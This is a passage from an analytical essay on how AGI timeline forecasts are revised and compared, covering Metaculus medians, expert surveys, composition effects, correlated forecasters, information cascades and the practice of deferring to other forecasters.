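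The group titled the update with the claim that the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI improves itself) looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. Mother Jones quoted a similar remark by Kokotajlo among the month's most alarmed statements. The group's forecast was a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, depending on the author, if nobody deliberately slows down. Despite having complained about newspapers in January, the group had again put a single year in a title and given the probability only in the text.

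### What a revision notice should state

A forecaster could prevent most of these misunderstandings with a short notice. It has to name the forecaster and the milestone, or readers will confuse Lifland's superintelligence forecast with Kokotajlo's AC forecast. It also has to give the same statistic for the old and new forecasts. The median is the obvious choice, but the chance of arrival by a fixed date is worth adding because the no-drift rule applies to it directly.

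The interval around a forecast shows how important a revision to its median is. In December 2025 Lifland's AC forecast had a median of mid-2032, a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. A change of a year or two in the median is modest compared with that 57-year range. If a forecaster becomes more confident but keeps the same median, as Kokotajlo nearly did in August, the change appears only in the interval.

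A forecaster should state any condition precisely enough that others can tell later whether it was met. She should also give two dates for each forecast, the day she made it and the day her data ends. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, mentioned that some of the model's inputs hadn't changed since December. A revision should also include the date of the old forecast, because forecasts can change between announcements. Lifland's AC median was mid-2032 in December, but the April update gives early 2032 as his starting point.

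Finally, she should divide the change among its causes, in months. Percentages don't work when causes offset each other, since a correction of plus six months and new data worth minus six leave a total change of zero. If she uses a model, she can change one input at a time and average the results over the possible orders, as in the April example. If she relies on judgement, rough guesses are still useful. She should also count further thought as a cause. In a comment under AI Futures Project's April update on LessWrong, another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at his numbers more closely and, without any new evidence, decided he was near Lifland on both the AC and TED-AI.

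A notice from an invented forecaster might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Her own view of when the Automated Coder arrives |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown of more than three months at the leading company |
| Dates | 1 July 2026, with data to 15 June; previously 1 April, with data to 10 March |
| Median | Mid-2028; previously late 2029 |
| 80% interval | Early 2027 to 2041; previously mid-2027 to 2045 |
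| Chance by the end of 2028 | 56%; previously 41% |
| Causes of the 18-month change | New AI models, 7 months earlier; revised measurements of old models, 5 earlier; a lower requirement for the AC, 8 earlier; a corrected error, 2 later |

Only seven months of her revision would be new information to someone who has already seen the revised measurements, has never used her model, and disagrees with her about the requirement.

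## Tracking revisions across a community

Few forecasters publish a notice like that, so people who want to know whether a community has changed its mind usually compare the group's median forecast on two dates. This can easily mislead them, because the median can move by years without anyone revising their forecast, or stay the same after nearly everyone has.

### The composition effect

Suppose five forecasters have AGI medians of 2030, 2034, 2040, 2050 and 2060, so the group's median is 2040. The two with the latest medians leave, and two newcomers join with medians of 2029 and 2032. The group's median is now 2032, eight years earlier, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average or median caused by a change in who is answering.

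For the mean, we can separate the composition effect from real revisions. If the group keeps its size and a share $s$ of its members stay,

$$\text{change in group mean}=s\times(\text{stayers' mean revision})+(1-s)\times(\text{newcomers' mean}-\text{leavers' mean})$$

Three of the five forecasters stayed and none of them revised their forecasts, so the first term is zero. The newcomers' mean is 2030.5 and the leavers' is 2055, so the group's mean moves 9.8 years earlier (0.4 × 24.5).

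Random turnover matters little in a large group, because the people who join forecast about the same dates, on average, as the people who leave. Turnover matters when people's forecasts affect whether they take part, for instance when rapid progress draws enthusiasts to a forecasting site, or when sceptics tire of questions about AGI and stop answering. The effect can be large because forecasters disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

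Asking the same people every time removes the effect, as long as nobody drops out. If the forecasters at 2050 and 2060 stop answering, the other three have a median of 2034, which looks like a six-year shortening from the original 2040. Comparing those three with their own earlier answers correctly shows no change.

That comparison is still biased if the people who drop out would have revised differently. Suppose the three who stay each move their dates two years earlier, and the two who left would have kept theirs. The average revision is 2 years among those who stayed but 1.2 years across all five. A fixed panel also stops resembling its field as new researchers arrive. Replacing part of the panel in each round would help, because the survey could then track changes of mind among the members who stay and use the new members to track how the field is changing.

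Even in a fixed group, the median can be a poor summary of the revisions. If the original five move to 2028, 2031, 2040, 2045 and 2050, four of them have shortened their timelines but the median is still 2040. If only the person at 2040 moves, to 2035, the median falls by five years. Anyone tracking a group should therefore report how many people moved each way and by how much, as well as the median.

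### A chart of named forecasters

Dan Schwarz's chart at FutureSearch follows named people, so newcomers can't shift its results. It has 13 individuals, plus rows for FutureSearch and the Metaculus community. To qualify, a person needed at least two forecasts with specific dates, some indication of uncertainty, and a definition of AGI close to Schwarz's, which is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

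Most of the forecasters shortened their timelines between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, was an exception. Then, during 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community lengthened theirs, and only Benjamin Todd shortened his. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised their timeline, including Schwarz, shortened it.

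The chart is better evidence about the direction of revisions than about their size or timing. Schwarz rounded the forecast dates to about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 or April 2026, so some forecasts from January 2026 appear under late 2025. This matters because the direction changed at around that time. The forecasters also stated their uncertainty in different ways, and Schwarz partly guessed when he converted their ranges into 80% intervals. A narrower interval may come from his conversion, so it can't show that a forecaster became more certain.

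He also accepted a range of definitions, including the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027* and the automation of 99% of remote work, and he acknowledged that some people had used different definitions at different times. When a forecaster changes definitions, the chart can show a revision even if their views haven't changed. This was partly the case when Greenblatt moved from full automation to "parity".

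The published revisions in early 2026 all shortened timelines, but they leave out people who reconsidered and changed nothing, since those people had little reason to publish. Schwarz doesn't say how many people revised. But a forecaster who had lengthened her timeline would have had as much reason to publish as one who had shortened it, so the lack of any lengthening is still evidence, though probably better evidence of the direction of the revisions than of how far the average forecaster moved.

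Schwarz also chose people whose track records he thought were the best. After several years of fast progress, that rule tends to favour people who expected it, so the group's dates are probably earlier than those of AI researchers in general. Most of the famous people in AI are missing because, as he points out, they rarely make specific predictions and hardly ever update them.

Revisions since April have also been toward earlier dates. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts slightly earlier, and in November they moved them much earlier. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who isn't on the chart, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, nearly doubling his odds, according to Inc. Russia.

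A collection of striking statements is a much worse guide to the community's views than a fixed list of names. Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine chose its quotations from the most alarmed influential people, and it noted that his timing was an outlier even among those who worry about AI takeover. If the next collection is more alarming, the community may have become more worried, or its most worried members may just be speaking publicly more often.

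### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Thousands of people on Metaculus forecast the same written question, so they all work from the same definition. The site has two main questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (opened January 2020) covers the easier milestone, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (opened August 2020) covers the harder one.

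Weakly general AI has to be a single system, and one of its required abilities is playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game. General AI also has to be a single system, and it must meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, and can send text, images and audio.
- It has general robotic skills.
- It scores at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and averages at least 90%.
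- It solves at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt.

The medians below come from Metaculus, copies of its pages kept by the Longterm Wiki, and reviews by 80,000 Hours and the research group Convergence Analysis.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | About 50 years away |
| February 2023 | | 2041 |
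| February 2024 | | 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Later in spring 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The general question's median date shifted earlier by ten years in the year to February 2024, when people were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between February and October 2025, it shifted later by about three years. 80,000 Hours reports that it shifted later by two years in the year to February 2026, but the shift is nearly three years if measured from the median on Metaculus' own February 2025 page.

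These medians reflect only the people who chose to answer. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and anyone can join at any time. The general question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by the end of October. If all of them counted equally and none of the newcomers gave general AI any chance before mid-2033, the newcomers alone could have made the median about three years later. That assumption is very extreme, so most of the change probably came from forecasters revising their predictions, but the medians alone aren't enough to tell how much.

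Metaculus also keeps counting a forecast after its author has stopped paying attention, although it gives recent forecasts more weight. Old forecasts make the median slow to respond to news, and they can assign probability to dates that have already passed. The site could reduce the problem by showing a second median based only on people who confirmed or changed their forecast in the past month. Comparing those people's forecasts with their own previous ones would also remove the composition effect.

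Manifold, a play-money prediction market, asks *When will the first general AI system be devised* under the same rules as Metaculus's general question, but has shown an expected year of about 2036. Much of the difference from Metaculus may come from Manifold reporting a mean instead of a median. Manifold's question also had only 23 traders.

Dashboards that pool several platforms into one date smooth out the quirks of each, but the platforms may be forecasting different things. In early 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave a 24% and 27% chance, respectively, that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, while Manifold's traders gave a 14% chance that AGI would arrive. A company can announce AGI without having built it, so these figures don't contradict each other, but their average isn't the probability of either event.

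Pooling can also cancel out real changes. The average of Metaculus' two medians was August 2030 at the end of October 2025 and September 2030 in late July 2026. A dashboard showing this average would have moved by about a month, although one median had shifted later by ten months and the other earlier by eight.

A worse problem arises when a question closes. If AI met the conditions for weakly general AI tomorrow and the dashboard dropped that question, the dashboard's pooled date would jump from 2030 to October 2032, even though AI had reached a milestone earlier than forecasters expected. This is another composition effect, caused by a change in the questions rather than the people.

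### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute reports experts, superforecasters and the public separately, so a change in the mix of groups can't affect the results.

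In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better with AI tools.

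The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a date of 2047.

These dates aren't comparable with a Metaculus median because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who held the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which is around 2057 if we draw a straight line between 2050 and 2065. The adjustment therefore adds about seven years to the published date of 2050, though the figures are medians of separate answers, so possibly no panelist held this combination of views.

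Forecasting what a panel will agree on is different from forecasting what AI can do. A panelist might expect AGI in 2040 but think her colleagues will take another five years to admit it. The answer could also depend on who is on the panel at the time. Such questions are also easy to misreport. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers discussed an error that arose from one such question. The blogger titotal wrote a full analysis, and the institute revised its report.

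Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. They shared a definition of AGI, roughly an AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% thought it already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. So about two-thirds expected AGI by 2031 or thought it had arrived, while the institute's median expert gave 2050. The Cybernews definition is much easier to meet, since it doesn't require AI to beat the best professionals in every office job.

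The institute had not repeated its AGI question when it published these results, so it can't yet show how individual panelists have revised their dates. It did repeat a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists answered on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture).

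Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Fifteen per cent raised their answer by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level. The averages rose only a little partly because large revisions in opposite directions cancelled out. If the institute had not tracked individuals, it could easily have concluded that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

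The panel's long timelines may come partly from expecting slow progress. Its near-term forecasts for METR's time horizon were too low, and other groups have made similar errors. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, the only person on the FutureSearch chart who shortened his timeline during 2025, found that his own forecasts were also too slow.

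### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its surveys cover far more researchers than the institute's panel, but each uses a new sample. The questions have hardly changed, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so rewording can't account for much of the change in results.

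Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the latest date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2042. For the automation of all occupations it gives 2098. The table adds the earlier results:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | 2061 | | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
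| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI forecast moved 12 years earlier. But AI Impacts had also changed whom it asked. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), invited people who had published at six academic venues instead of two and got nearly four times as many responses. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, so real revisions are the obvious explanation for most of the change. Comparing only researchers from the two original venues would remove the effect of adding venues, though the two surveys would still have mostly different respondents.

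For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers have shorter timelines than academics, the survey's 2042 date is later than the field as a whole would give. Their growing absence would also hide some of the shortening in timelines since earlier surveys.

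The gap between the two milestones remains hard to explain. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The gap has nearly halved since 2022, because the date for occupations moved 66 years earlier while the date for HLMI moved 17. Researchers may be getting more consistent, but a 66-year shift in two years shows that the original date for occupations wasn't very firm.

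The publication delay has probably caused the most confusion. AI Impacts collected the 2042 answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, gave 2047 as the date from the latest large survey. The respondents answered before reasoning models became common, before many forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025, and before coding agents took off, so their answers belong with the shortening of 2023 and 2024. Someone who plots the surveys by publication date will instead see researchers shortening their timelines in autumn 2026, just as Kokotajlo and Legg did. We have no AI Impacts result for the period since December 2024.

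Joining up different surveys creates even stranger trends. Convergence Analysis lists a 2012–13 survey that gave 2040 for HLMI (a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person), a 2018 survey that gave 2068 for AI doing 99% of paid tasks, and a 2019 survey that gave 2060 for 90% of economically relevant tasks. In this series, experts seem to have lengthened their timelines by 28 years and then begun to shorten them. But the 2012–13 milestone was easier than the other two, so part of the apparent lengthening probably comes from the definitions. The surveys also asked different groups of people.

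### Opposite movements over the same months

Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI was ten months later on 26 July 2026 than on 30 October 2025. But from January to April 2026, everyone on Schwarz's chart who revised their forecast moved it earlier. Differences in definitions, resolution rules or membership could produce such a conflict, and so could stale forecasts.

The general question's median moved eight months earlier over the same period, which helps narrow down these explanations. The general and weak questions are on the same site, probably share many forecasters, and both have stale forecasts. Membership and staleness therefore can't easily explain why the two medians moved in opposite directions. The cause is more likely something about the questions themselves.

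One important difference is how soon people expected an answer. At the end of August 2025, forecasters on the weak question gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. By late July 2026, the milestone had not arrived, though they had given it roughly a 36% chance of arriving by then. Removing that 36% and rescaling the rest puts the median around spring or summer 2029. The actual median was August 2028. The passage of time without arrival could therefore account for all of the lengthening, and could have caused much more than occurred.

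Waiting affected the forecast on the general question much less, because that question's lower quartile at the end of October was three years away. Good news about AI could therefore outweigh the small effect of a few months without general AI. Forecasters may well have responded to the same news on the weak question, but waiting hid its effect there.

The resolution rules probably added to the delay. Nobody can resolve the weak question until a single system has passed all the tests, and AI companies have little reason to spend time on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave the Atari game and the single-system rule as reasons for betting against it. When that market opened, Metaculus' median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. A forecaster could think that AI has been capable of every task for a year and still expect the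 question to stay open until 2028. A companion question about whether AI *could* pass, with experts as judges, would show how much later the median is because forecasters expect a wait before somebody runs the tests.

The definitions also affected which news was relevant. The people on Schwarz's chart were forecasting the automation of most cognitive work, and in early 2026 they saw agents complete long programming projects. This was strong evidence about their milestone, but weak evidence about playing an Atari game. It was more relevant to the general question, which includes programming, though robotics may still delay that milestone. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet even the general criteria would fall short of AGI, but only seven people had traded.

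Stale forecasts would make the Metaculus median respond late to everything, including the passage of time. They may be why the weak question's median moved less than the waiting calculation implies, since people who never return don't remove probability from dates that have passed. Or active forecasters may have seen news of progress and moved their forecasts earlier. We could tell these explanations apart with a median of recent forecasts, but not with the overall median. Some of the lengthening in 2026 may also have come from people updating their forecasts for the first time since mid-2025.

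Newcomers could have caused only a small part of the 16-month shift in the weak question's median between late August 2025 and July 2026. The number of forecasters grew from 1,674 to about 1,800 over that period. With everyone counted equally, the newcomers would have moved the median about five months later even if they had all put all of their probability after August 2028. Recency weighting would give them more influence, but to explain the shift they would also have to be far more sceptical than the existing forecasters.

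Membership matters much more for the dates themselves. 80,000 Hours reports forecasts from two other groups that used Metaculus' definition of general AI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters with more interest in AI, gave it about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the 18-year difference, but Samotsvety's members probably also had much shorter timelines to begin with.

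Group membership may also help explain why Schwarz's forecasters all moved the same way. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists answered a question about AI's impact twice, nine months apart, nearly as many made large downward revisions as large upward ones. The comparison is imperfect because that question covers a different outcome and the nine months include the second half of 2025, when many timelines were getting longer. But the institute's panelists come from many fields, while Schwarz's forecasters mostly follow the same few AI companies closely, so a shift that is unanimous on his chart could be much weaker among experts in general.

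## Learning from other people's revisions

Everyone on Schwarz's chart who revised their timelines in early 2026 moved them in the same direction, and he took that as a reason to revise his too. How far a forecaster should follow others depends on why they revised. They may have evidence she lacks, have reasoned better about evidence she shares, or have copied someone whose revision she has already counted.

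### Why the other person moved

Suppose a friend at an AI company raises her probability of AGI by the end of 2028 from 20% to 50%. Her odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 4. A public benchmark result accounts for a factor of 2, and an unreleased model accounts for the other factor of 2. The invented forecaster of the earlier sections is at 25% and has already taken the benchmark into account, so she should multiply her odds by 2 for the unreleased model, which takes her to 40%. If she adopted the friend's 50%, she would be adopting the friend's prior as well as her evidence.

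She can do this only because she knows where the friend started. In a comment under Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a reader cites a rule for people who have no evidence of their own: multiply your odds by the other person's odds. If our forecaster applied it to someone at 33%, her probability would fall from 25% to 14%, because under this rule any probability below 50% lowers hers. That is right if the other person started at 50%, but if he started at 20%, his evidence raised his probability and should raise hers too. A revision is more useful to her than a single forecast because it shows which way the evidence moved him.

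If the friend has seen nothing new, her revision suggests that one of them has misread the evidence they share. Our forecaster can ask for the argument and judge it. When she can't judge it, she has to decide how much weight to give her own reading. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) takes the strong position that, other things being equal, you should give no more weight to a claim seeming true to you than to it seeming true to someone else, and that you should believe whatever an idealised expert consensus implies.

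It's hard to say whose consensus on AGI timelines someone should defer to. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AGI more than a decade earlier. Someone who wants to defer still has to choose between them, and her own opinion about AGI will probably influence the choice.

If someone revised his timeline only because the friend did, his revision gives our forecaster no new evidence once she has counted the friend's. But she may not be able to tell that he was following the friend, because he publishes the same kind of number as everyone else.

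### How many opinions fifteen forecasters amount to

Forecasters tend to make the same errors even when nobody copies, because they read the same papers and try the same AI models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. For $n$ equally reliable forecasters whose errors all have correlation $r$ with each other, the effective number of independent opinions is

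$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The reasoning is the same as for Kokotajlo's three methods. If each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the group's average has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. This equals $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the variance for $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent forecasters. However many people join, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$.

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 15 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
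|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.7, fifteen forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A sixteenth of the same kind adds only 0.002 to that number, while an equally reliable person whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds 1. So it helps to look for well-informed people who work from different evidence. Forecasters may be inclined to do the opposite. Another of Clarke's readers describes "anti-deference", in which people hear a sceptic such as Gary Marcus, notice that nobody they respect takes him seriously, and become more confident that AGI is near.

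Correlations between experts as high as 0.7 are common in other fields. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports an average of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But forecasts can be more correlated than their errors, since two accurate forecasters agree because both are right.

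Nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors on AGI dates until AGI arrives. Short-term questions that have resolved could give a rough figure. In Broomell and Budescu's model of how experts form opinions, correlation between the pieces of information is the most important cause of agreement. Experts who see the same information and weigh it identically differ only by random noise. Averaging their forecasts removes the noise, but not any error in the information itself.

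That is close to what happened in early 2026, when most of the people on the chart had seen the same coding agents and the same METR results. Suppose our forecaster has seen neither, and that one such person's revision would by itself justify a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would take her from 25% to 33%. If fifteen people revised this way and she treated them as independent, she would multiply her odds by 1.5 fifteen times and end up above 99%. If their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, she should instead multiply her odds by 1.5 to the power of 1.4, or about 1.8, which takes her to 37%. The other fourteen people therefore add four points.

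Most forecasters had used the agents themselves. If our forecaster had already gone from 25% to 33% on her own, she is in effect a sixteenth member of the group, and learning that the rest agree should move her from 33% to 37%. If she had instead used the same agents and thought they had no bearing on AGI, then fifteen equally reliable people have read the evidence differently, and by the same calculation she should move from 25% to 36%. She should move less if she has good reason to think she is the better judge.

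### Deference on the record

Forecasters rarely say how much of a revision came from other people, but AI Futures Project has documented several cases. For example, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months instead of about 3.5 in the uplift method, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement. In the simple uplift model, this deference could have shifted his date for the Automated Coder by up to six months.

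In 2021, Lifland generally assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased or selected towards short timelines, according to AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts. In mid-2024 he moved his own median three years earlier, and he thinks that spending time around people with shorter timelines was part of the reason. He may have learned things from them that justified the change, but without a record of his reasons, nobody can check whether he did or just got used to their views.

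In April 2026, AI Futures Project gave only a little weight to the early dates predicted by researchers at AI companies, noting that many other researchers had longer timelines. It argued that the predictions of an Automated Coder by 2029 must still be some evidence for it, because if nobody at the companies expected one by then, that would be a good reason for doubt.

This follows from the no-drift rule, but the evidence could be very weak. Suppose a forecaster gives an Automated Coder by 2029 a 30% chance. Because the companies employ thousands of people, she thinks at least some company researchers would predict it in 99% of the worlds where it is coming and 90% of the worlds where it isn't. If nobody predicted it, her probability should fall to 4%. If some do, it should rise only to 32%.

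A better reason to listen to company researchers is that they see models before the public does. METR's November report largely supported what Anthropic had been saying about its own progress.

The main reasons for discounting forecasts from AI company employees are selection and commercial interest. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and the company gains if investors believe them. Around the end of 2024, Cotra wrote that company employees didn't seem to think as rigorously as the researchers she trusted most. Some employees had also predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, as she would expect from their incentives and social climate. Someone replied that even their practical experience was easy to overrate, because most don't spend their days testing how much work AI agents can do.

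Selection is a stronger reason to discount an AI company employee's AGI date than to discount her later revision of it. If she joined because she expected AGI by 2028, that date is mostly evidence of who joins the company. If she later moves it to 2027, selection doesn't explain the change, although we may hear less from colleagues who moved the other way and left. Commercial interest could distort both the original date and the revision, especially if the company is raising money.

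### Information cascades

In an information cascade, forecasters who learn from each other in sequence can settle on a wrong answer even though each person reasons well. Suppose each forecaster has private evidence that points to the truth two-thirds of the time, and each announces only "short" or "long" after hearing everyone before her. The first two say "short". The third has evidence for "long", but two opinions outweigh one, so she says "short" as well. Everyone after her is in the same position, so nobody's later evidence becomes public.

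If people whose evidence is exactly balanced follow their own signals, the cascade settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. If fifteen people instead announced their private evidence without listening to each other, the majority would be wrong only 9% of the time.

AGI forecasters publish probabilities and dates, which reveal more than a single word would. If everyone published exact probabilities and readers knew whose forecasts each person had already taken into account, they could work out each person's own evidence. But readers usually don't know whose forecasts a person has taken into account. Convergence Analysis considered cascades as one explanation for why so many forecasts fell within a few decades of each other. It suggested that some surveyed members of the public may have been repeating predictions from Metaculus or AI companies, but thought it extremely difficult to tell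 which forecasts were repetitions.

Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who reported a timeline had worked one out, and that everything the community knew might come from the same ten or so people. Hearing the same few views repeatedly would then make readers too confident. Groups of friends might also converge on a date without good reason.

Clarke ran a survey in October 2022, which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. Respondents could name the three sources they deferred to most. The most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

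The survey probably overstates how independent people's views were. Anyone could respond, and people may like to say that they have their own view. One person who thought they had probably said this later admitted that they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Respondents who named less famous people may also have been deferring to Cotra indirectly, if those people relied on her.

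The survey is four years old, and who defers to whom has changed since. When Cotra criticised the company employees, she also wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who had much more experience with the best AI models. Greenblatt's views shifted Kokotajlo's in August 2025 and again a year later. In its essay on Anthropic's prediction, Redwood Research thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Treating Greenblatt, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland as four separate opinions therefore counts some of the same judgements several times.

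Forecasters have good reason to discuss their work, since discussion catches mistakes, but it can make the group's average less accurate even as each forecaster improves. Suppose discussion among fifteen forecasters cuts the variance of each person's error by 20% but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.7. The error variance of the group's average then rises from 53% to 58% of one forecaster's original variance. Discussion therefore helps a reader who follows a single forecaster and slightly hurts one who averages all fifteen.

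### Publishing two views

One remedy is for forecasters to publish both an independent view, which leaves out the mere fact that other people disagree, and an all-things-considered view, which includes it. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives the example of someone who puts a claim at 80% on her own assessment but at 60% once she accounts for her peers' views. Lewis thinks the 80% is usually more helpful to publish, because other people can combine it with their own estimates without counting anyone's opinion twice. He thinks the 60% is mainly for her own use.

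The difference can matter even among three people. Suppose Kokotajlo's own estimate of the uplift doubling time is 3.5 months, and Lifland and Greenblatt each think it is 7 months, a figure invented for this example. The average of the three independent views is 5.8 months. If Kokotajlo publishes only the 5 months he reached by deferring to the other two, a reader who averages the three estimates gets 6.3 months. In the simple model, that increase delays the Automated Coder by about two months.

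The drawback of publishing an independent view is that it is a worse forecast whenever other people know something the forecaster doesn't, and a reader who notices only that number will be less accurate. Newspapers have already confused AI Futures Project's mode with its median, so they could easily confuse an independent forecast with one that defers to others. One forecaster, who usually publishes probabilities close to his independent view to avoid cascades, said that deference would make his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but not by much. Publishing his independent view therefore probably makes his forecast only slightly less accurate, but it also does little to prevent cascades.

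He also found it hard to separate the two views completely, because he had formed his own by talking to many people. Robin Hanson raised a similar problem in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, when he asked whether something you looked up in an encyclopedia is your own impression, and whether it still is if you only vaguely remember looking it up long ago. By the usual convention, a forecaster who finds an argument convincing can include it in her independent view. But one of Clarke's readers thinks people often accept a technical argument mainly because they trust the person making it, who may never have mentioned the counterarguments, and then mistake their deference for their own reasoning.

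AI Futures Project publishes its model's results beside its authors' all-things-considered forecasts, but this doesn't solve the same problem. In January 2026, Lifland put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than his model did, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. He was adjusting for gaps in the model, not for other people's opinions. Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when setting one of the model's inputs, so a reader who used only the model's results would still count their views twice.

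Forecasters can separate the views more reliably by writing down a number before they see anyone else's. *EA Concepts* similarly recommends that people in group discussions share their initial impressions, even if they have since changed their minds. This works for a new question or a new AI model, but it can't recover what Kokotajlo would think about AGI if he had never met Lifland.

For older opinions, the simplest improvement is Clarke's suggestion that people say whom they are deferring to and how. Someone might say that she put her own numbers into another person's model after half an hour's thought, or that she just uses Cotra's date. A revision notice could list deference among its causes, such as "six months later, out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt", so that a reader who had already counted those two people's views could remove the six-month shift.
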